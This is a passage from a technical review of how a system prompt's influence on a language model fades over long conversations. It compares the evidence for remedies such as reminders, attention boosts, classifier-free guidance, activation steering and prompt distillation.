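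Such losses can't reverse themselves because of a general result in information theory: applying the same random process to two sets of starting texts can't make them easier to tell apart, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A long conversation is less restrictive because the earlier text stays in the window, but that text must compete for attention with more text as the conversation grows.

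### Editing the stored states

A prompt can be removed midway through a generation in two ways. If the model reprocesses the remaining text without the prompt, the prompt can affect what follows only through the words already generated. If the software deletes only the prompt's cached keys and values, the later tokens keep theirs, which the model computed while the prompt was present and which may hold information that the words don't show.

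In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing a model's stored keys and values changes its persona. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer a question about a dead sourdough starter as a terse emergency nurse. As the model wrote, they replaced its stored keys and values with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding-bootcamp graduate. Replacing them in layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the graduate's typical words and phrases per 100 words, in fairly varied text. Replacing them in every layer produced 24.8, but the output became repetitive. Replacing them in layers 1 to 8 had almost no effect.

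The replacement states came from text that the graduate persona had written, so they mixed the prompt's influence with that of different words. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both prompts preceded exactly the same generated tokens. They measured how much closer the hidden state in layer 28 was to the graduate than to the nurse:

| Layers replaced | Different generated text | Same generated text |
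|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 9–20 | +3.83 | +3.60 |
| 21–31 | +4.09 | +2.42 |
| All | +3.96 | +2.83 |

Positive values are closer to the graduate. With the middle layers replaced, the shift was nearly as large when the words were identical, so the stored states carried persona information that the words alone can't explain. This is evidence against the idea that the prompt's influence survives in the text through the visible words alone.

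The experiment doesn't show how long the information lasts. The main runs were only 50 tokens long and used one pair of personas and one question. The replaced states also included the system prompt's, so the information could have come from direct attention to the prompt instead of relay. The graduate persona's typical words include "um" and "oh no", so text that is merely breaking down can also affect the behavioural score.

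### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment to settle this would vary the prompt, the later text and the length of that text independently. The system prompt could contain one rule that affects every sentence, such as writing in French, and one that applies only occasionally, such as ending any answer about refunds with a reference number. One of four texts, all with the same number of tokens, would follow the prompt: the model's own output under the prompt, meaningless filler, ordinary prose on the same subject, or text that breaks both rules. The lengths could range from 500 to 32,000 tokens.

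At the end, a question about refunds would call for both rules. The researchers would compare three versions of each run:

1. The original prompt stays in place.
2. A neutral prompt of the same length replaces it, and the model reads all the later text afresh.
3. The neutral prompt's keys and values replace the original ones, but the later tokens keep their stored states.

Replacing the prompt with a neutral one is better than deleting it, because deletion would change every later token's position and might remove an attention sink. The experiment would measure the log-odds that the model follows each rule. In a separate copy of each run, the experimenter would ask the model to state the rules.

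Under pure dilution, the difference in log-odds between versions 1 and 2 would shrink with length at the same rate after all four texts. Under overwriting, the rule-breaking text would make the model less likely to follow either rule, but the difference would stay the same at every length. If the prompt's influence persists only through the generated text, the model in version 2 would keep writing French after its own French output but would leave out the reference number. If the model still included the number in version 3 but not in version 2, the stored states of later tokens must have relayed the rule.

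## How far prompts alone can steer, and what can be added

In the proposed experiment, the model should rely less on the prompt to keep writing in French than to end refund answers with a reference number. Every French sentence already in the text indicates which language to use, but the text may contain no example of the refund rule by the time a customer asks for a refund.

The text a model has already written seems to reinforce an instruction that shows in every sentence, while a rule that rarely applies still depends on the prompt when it is needed. This is an inference from the evidence on fading, not a measured result.

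### What a prompt can sustain unaided

The text a model has already written best sustains an instruction when it leaves little doubt about how to continue. One French sentence makes another almost certain, which would explain why language outlasted the other features in Xiang's free-generation test. The main risk is that the model stops following the instruction and doesn't return to it. Suppose a model writing in French has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching to another language at each sentence. If the prompt is strong enough to give it a 1-in-2 chance of returning at each later sentence, it writes French 99.8% of the time in the long run. If the chance of returning is also 1 in 1,000, that figure eventually falls to 50%. A weakened prompt may therefore have no visible effect until the first lapse.

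Tone and personality also show in every sentence, but they come in degrees, so each reply can slip a little closer to the model's default. How long they last depends on how closely the model copies them from its earlier replies. When the simulated students in Leins and colleagues' study received no reminders, their average symptom score, on a scale from 0 to 54, fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four. If the default score is zero, this drop to 28% over twelve replies is what would happen if each reply kept 90% of the symptoms in the one before. If each reply kept 99%, the score would still be at 89% of its starting value.

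Whether the model applies a rarely used rule depends on how strongly the later question draws its attention to that rule. The word "refund" appears in both the refund rule and the customer's question, which should help the model apply the rule. The model may be less likely to apply a rule such as "never give medical advice" to a question about doubling a dose of ibuprofen, because the rule and the question have less in common.

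The first time an instruction applies matters most, because the model's response sets an example. If the model includes a reference number in its first refund answer, it can do the same in later ones, but it can also copy an answer that leaves the number out. Following a prohibition, such as keeping a discount code secret, adds no visible example of the rule to the text, and a single lapse puts the code into the conversation. A developer can avoid that risk by leaving the code out of the prompt.

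### Repeating the prompt and sending reminders

A developer who can't change the model can still repeat the prompt during the conversation. If all tokens get equal attention, repeating a P-token prompt after every m tokens of other text keeps its combined share of attention at about P/(P + m), however long the conversation gets. For example, a 100-token prompt repeated after every 900 other tokens keeps about 10% of the attention, while a single copy would have only 1% after 9,900 other tokens. Repeating it adds about 11% more text to process and store.

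In 1,200 conversations, Leins and colleagues tested interventions that need fewer resources. They sent either the complete persona prompt (about 160 words) or a 20-word reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. They sent three of these messages at fixed points in some conversations, and in others sent one whenever the symptom score had moved more than about four points from its starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and wrote a tailored correction of two to four sentences.

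| Message | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | When the score drifts | 10.6 | 27% |
| Complete persona prompt | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Complete persona prompt | When the score drifts | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction | When the score drifts | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers the period after turn 8, when messages could begin to have an effect. Waiting for drift gave no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It also used more messages, typically four or five reminders or persona prompts per conversation instead of three. A fixed schedule is simpler because it doesn't require the judge models' ratings during the conversation.

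The tailored corrections look far better, but the test favoured them. The model that wrote them was given the ratings on the same 18 questions used for the final score, so it could target those questions directly. Leins and colleagues also never tested tailored corrections on a fixed schedule, and they call this part of the study exploratory.

The effect of each message wore off quickly. With fixed timing, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points between ratings when a short reminder came in between, and by 4.77 when none did. With the complete prompt, the score rose by 0.82 when a message came in between and fell by 5.19 when none did. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the intervals without a message include the steep decline at the start. The software removed each message after one reply, so any lasting effect had to come through that reply, and one reply in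 character apparently did little to keep the next ones in character.

*ContextEcho* tested an "anchor", a reminder that stays in the conversation and consists of two short exchanges totaling about 78 tokens. One tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the other shows it how to answer with a single shell command. In ten coding sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the anchor raised the score for the usual assistant manner from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Stating the same instructions twice, without the demonstration, scored 2.99 but used about 160 tokens.

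Any structured interruption produces some of the gain, since similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16. The rest is less impressive than it looks because the anchor nearly supplies the answers to the test questions. It includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the questions are about the model's favourite programming language and the code it finds most beautiful.

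The two exchanges also had different effects when each was tried alone. The reminder about being an assistant restored the assistant manner, but only about 30% of replies followed the required command format. The demonstration brought compliance with the format to about 95% but did not restore the manner. A reminder seems to help mainly with what it mentions, so a general instruction to stay on task may not get the model to follow a specific rule again.

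The anchor's effect, however, was still close to the maximum 100 messages later, and inserting it again every 30 messages made no visible difference. The effect of a message that restated the session's original goal faded. Leaving a reminder in the conversation may therefore be better than deleting it after one reply, though the two studies measured different behaviours.

### Giving the prompt more attention

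With access to the model's internals, a developer can raise the prompt's attention share without adding text. Li and colleagues proposed a method called split-softmax. Let π be the prompt's share in one head, and choose an exponent k between 0 and 1. The method rescales each weight a as follows:

prompt tokens: a′ = a · π^k / π

all other tokens: a′ = a · (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The weights still sum to one, and the prompt's new share is π^k. If the prompt has 1% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to 10%. Each prompt token gets ten times its previous weight, and every other token keeps about 91% of its previous weight. Smaller values of k have a stronger effect, and k = 1 changes nothing.

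Split-softmax slows the decline in the prompt's share of attention but doesn't stop it. As the original share π approaches zero, so does the adjusted share π^k. Under equal weighting, the share falls as 1/t^k instead of 1/t. The formula therefore sets no minimum share, although Leins and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing one at any length.

An attention sink can also take most of the added attention, because the method keeps the proportions among the prompt's tokens unchanged. Suppose a sink at the start of the prompt gets 50% of the attention and the instructions get 0.5%. With k = 0.5, their combined share rises from 50.5% to 71%, but the instructions' share rises only to 0.7%. Leaving the sink out of the calculation would avoid this.

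The method that Yang and colleagues call LaPA² instead changes the scores before softmax, with a boost of the same logarithmic form that Xiang used to cancel dilution. It adds α·ln(l/P) to the score of every prefix token, where P is the length of the prefix, l is the total length of the text, and α sets the strength (it is not the decay exponent). If all scores are otherwise equal, the prefix's share becomes

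share = P·(l/P)^α / (P·(l/P)^α + l − P)

For α between 0 and 1, the prompt's share of attention falls as 1/l^(1−α). At α = 1 it levels off at one half, and above 1 it rises towards 100%, leaving almost no attention for anything else. The table compares the methods for a 100-token prompt. It also includes a constant boost, which multiplies each prompt token's weight by ten before softmax normalises the weights.

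| Total length | No change | Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | LaPA², α = 0.5 | Constant boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 32% | 26% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1% |

Split-softmax and LaPA² do nearly the same thing here. The constant boost gives the prompt more attention early on, and less in very long texts, than a boost that grows with length. The growing boost should therefore work better only beyond 10,000 tokens in this example.

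Yang and colleagues report that LaPA² improved control over sentiment, topic and toxicity with six prefix methods and four models of 355 million to 13 billion parameters. LaPA² requires no training and no extra runs of the model, whereas two earlier designs for the same problem needed additional trained modules. The longest texts had 512 tokens, so the tests don't cover the lengths at which the growing boost matters most. LaPA² also has an optional second boost for the user's prompt, because strong control by the prefix can weaken that prompt's effect on the text.

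### Amplifying the difference the prompt makes

Classifier-free guidance works on the next-token probabilities. The software runs the model twice on the same text, once with the system prompt s and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

ln p̂(w) = ln p(w | text) + γ · [ln p(w | s, text) − ln p(w | text)]

It then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Setting γ = 1 gives the model's ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect. The second run roughly doubles the computation for each token.

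The bracketed term is the prompt's influence given the text so far, so guidance can only multiply what is left of that influence. If the prompt raises a word's log-probability by 1, guidance with γ = 1.5 adds another 0.5. If the prompt's effect later falls to 0.1, guidance adds only 0.05. Guidance can't restore an influence that has disappeared, though it may still help when a relevant question makes a rule in the prompt affect the output again.

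Li and colleagues compared guidance with split-softmax and prompt repetition in LLaMA2-chat-70B. They chose one system prompt from each of their five categories and tested all twenty ordered pairs in 16-turn conversations. Prompt repetition inserted the system prompt before each user message with a set probability. Because these methods can damage the model's other abilities, they also asked it questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at the fourth turn. They compared how well each method kept the model to its prompt at the same drop in MMLU score.

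Guidance helped a lot in the first round but much less in later ones, as we would expect from the formula. Split-softmax did better than repetition near the start of the conversation but worse in later turns. Overall, it matched repetition without using up context, and it could strengthen the prompt's influence further if the developer accepted a larger drop in MMLU score. The comparison used only five system prompts and one 2023 model, so the ranking may not carry over to other models.

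Dilution could explain why repeating the prompt works better than split-softmax in later turns. Repetition adds new copies of the prompt as the text grows, while split-softmax boosts the original prompt's share of attention, which keeps shrinking. A repeated prompt is also more recent, which helps if the model favours nearby text.

### More French, and more talk about French

Xiang also tried the logarithmic boost on chat models with the system prompt "answer only in French". At half strength, the boost raised the share of 2,048-token outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. These shares imply that the chance of switching out of French at each token fell from about 1 in 1,750 to 1 in 33,000. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, 84% of outputs were entirely in French without a boost, and the boosts raised this to between 94% and 100%.

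In the larger model, a constant boost with the same average strength worked just as well. This isn't surprising, because a logarithmic boost grows slowly. For a 40-token prompt, the half-strength boost rises only from 1.6 to 2.0 over the second half of the output, between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The test shows that extra attention to the instruction helps, but its outputs are too short to show whether the boost needs to grow.

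Increasing a model's attention to an instruction may also make it write about the instruction, which limits the method. In the larger model, the share of outputs with text about the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%, though much of this text was filler after the end of the story.

Xiang also ran 32 eight-turn conversations for each setting, in which the user asked in English for the next chapter of a story and the model could end its replies naturally. Without a boost, 25 of the 32 stayed in French throughout. The count was 27 with the weaker logarithmic boost and 29 with the stronger one, and 27 and 28 with the matching constant boosts. These differences are too small to rank the methods or to establish that any of them helped.

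In these conversations, the extra talk about the instruction appeared mostly in the first reply and was worse with the constant boost than with the logarithmic one. In the long single outputs, the constant boost caused less of it. The timing of the boosts may explain both results. A constant boost acts at full strength from the first word, while a logarithmic one starts near zero and is strongest late in the text, where the single outputs contained filler.

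All of these tests used an instruction to write in French, which each French sentence in the output reinforces. They don't show whether a boost helps a model follow a rule that applies only sometimes, such as adding a reference number when someone asks about a refund. In other work, even a mild boost slightly worsened a small model's predictions of unrelated text. A developer should therefore test a boost on both the rules that matter and ordinary requests.

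### A vector that doesn't dilute

Activation steering bypasses attention to the prompt. The software adds the same vector v to the hidden state at every position, with a strength c:

h′(t) = h(t) + c·v

The addition is as large at token 10,000 as at token 10, because softmax doesn't divide it among the tokens in the window. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting one average hidden state from another, as in *The Assistant Axis*. Todd and colleagues found vectors that steer a model's output when added to new prompts, and Li and colleagues describe this as a way to distil a prompt without repeating it.

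In principle, a developer could average the prompt offset over many texts shortly after the prompt and use the resulting vector to replace whatever fades later. With a decay exponent of 0.6, about three-quarters of the offset at token 100 would have to be replaced by token 1,000. A fixed vector could restore only the part of the offset that is the same for every text, and in trained models some of the offset depends on the text. This suggestion follows from the measurements but has not been tested.

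A constant push suits behaviours that should always be present, such as a formal tone. It works poorly for a refund rule, which applies only under a certain condition and calls for specific content. Contrary text can also outweigh the push, as it can a prompt.

Steering can also reduce the quality of the text. It changes every token, including those that needed no correction, and strong steering can produce hidden states unlike any the later layers received in training. The output may then become incoherent or repetitive, much like the text Sun and colleagues got when they replaced stored states in every layer. Steering does not always work, either. *ContextEcho* tried it along one direction and did not recover the score for the assistant manner.

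Activation capping, which *The Assistant Axis* introduces, limits the damage by correcting only hidden states that have moved too far. If v has length 1 and τ is the lowest acceptable projection onto it, then

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·v)·v

If the limit τ is 2, capping raises a hidden state's projection from 0.5 to 2 but leaves a projection of 3 unchanged. The researchers chose the limit from the model's normal range along the assistant direction. Capping reduced harmful responses with little loss on tests of general ability.

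Capping protects the persona that training produced, but not whatever behaviour a system prompt asks for. If the prompt tells the model to play an anxious student, the role may push the hidden states past the limit, and capping would then work against the prompt. A developer would need a different direction for each prompted behaviour, and evidence that the direction captures that behaviour.

### Training the prompt into the weights

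Prompt distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. The original model p reads the prompt x, while the copy q does not. Training adjusts q to reduce the difference between their next-token predictions, averaged over many texts y and positions t:

loss = average of KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After training, the behaviour takes up no space in the context window, and a longer text can't dilute it.

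The method could reproduce the fading it is meant to prevent. If the original model hardly uses the prompt at token 5,000, the copy learns to hardly use it there too. Training on short texts avoids this problem but doesn't teach the copy how to behave in long ones. The original model might give the copy better predictions to learn from if the prompt were placed directly before each reply. If a rule in the prompt rarely applies, the training texts also need to include cases where it does, or the copy will have little chance to learn it.

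A prompt is easy to edit, while changing a distilled rule requires another training run. Distillation may be worthwhile for a fixed persona with many users, but not for a shop that updates its refund policy every month. It also means developers can no longer check exactly which instructions the model has received.

Some evidence suggests that training can reduce drift. Leins and colleagues cite work in which Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded models for staying consistent with a persona over several turns, which cut inconsistency by more than 55%. Later text can still outweigh trained behaviour, as the drift reported in *The Assistant Axis* showed.

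### The remedies compared

The effects in the table come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Route | Evidence | Main costs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt repetition | Text | Less drift, especially in later turns (Li and colleagues) | Context space, some loss on MMLU | LLaMA2-chat-70B |
| Short reminder or full prompt | Text | Decline 22–38% slower (Leins and colleagues) | About 20 or 160 words each time | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 35B |
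| Tailored correction | Text | Decline 87% slower, on the measure used to write it (Leins and colleagues) | Judge models and a monitoring model | The same four |
| Anchor | Text | Assistant manner up from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3 (*ContextEcho*) | About 78 tokens | Claude Sonnet 5 for these scores |
| Split-softmax | Attention | Equal to or better than repetition for the same loss on MMLU (Li and colleagues) | Access to the model, some loss on MMLU | LLaMA2-chat-70B |
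| LaPA² | Attention | Better control in texts of up to 512 tokens (Yang and colleagues) | Access to the model | Four models, 355 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Attention boost | Attention | Fully French outputs up from 31% to 94% in the smaller model (Xiang) | Access to the model, more talk about the instruction | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters |
| Classifier-free guidance | Next-token probabilities | Strong in the first round, weaker later (Li and colleagues) | A second run for every token, some loss on MMLU | LLaMA2-chat-70B |
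| Activation capping | Hidden states | Fewer harmful responses (*The Assistant Axis*) | Access to the model, a suitable direction | Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Training on human feedback | Weights | More attention to the prompt, but still a decline (Li and colleagues) | Training data and a training run | LLaMA2-7B |

Developers who use a commercial model through an API can usually use only the text remedies. The most sensible first step is probably to restate the specific rule shortly before it is likely to apply. For example, software could add the refund rule whenever a customer's message mentions a return, and add nothing in other turns. This suits rarely used rules better than repeating the whole prompt at regular intervals, but none of these studies tested it.

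### Do newer models need any of this?

Newer models are trained more on long conversations, which could make these remedies unnecessary. This is possible despite dilution, because training might lead some attention heads to score a relevant instruction far above other text. Xiang measured hidden states only in pretrained models, and notes that the system prompt's influence may fade at a different rate in a model trained on dialogue.

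Li and colleagues' test showed early signs of such progress. GPT-3.5 kept to its system prompt better than LLaMA2-chat-70B did, and its adherence fell by about 10%.

But recent models can still drift. In the September 2026 extension of *ContextEcho*, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points on the three-point scale, larger than any in the original comparison. GPT-6 hardly drifted, but the test measured its trained assistant manner, so the result doesn't show how long GPT-6 follows a rule that appears only in a system prompt. Leins and colleagues tested a prompted persona on recent models, and on average it faded under every remedy they tried.

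Better training may also change which failures remain. A model could learn to look up a refund rule reliably and still adapt its tone to the user, because users often want that. Simply making it favour the prompt more could lead it to ignore reasonable requests or keep mentioning the instructions.

A developer can check whether a particular product needs a remedy by making two copies of many conversations and asking the same refund question at turn 2 in one copy and at turn 50 in the other. If the required reference number appears equally often at both turns, a reminder of that rule would lengthen the prompt for little benefit. If it appears less often at turn 50, the developer can repeat the test with the rule restated just before the question to see whether a reminder is enough.
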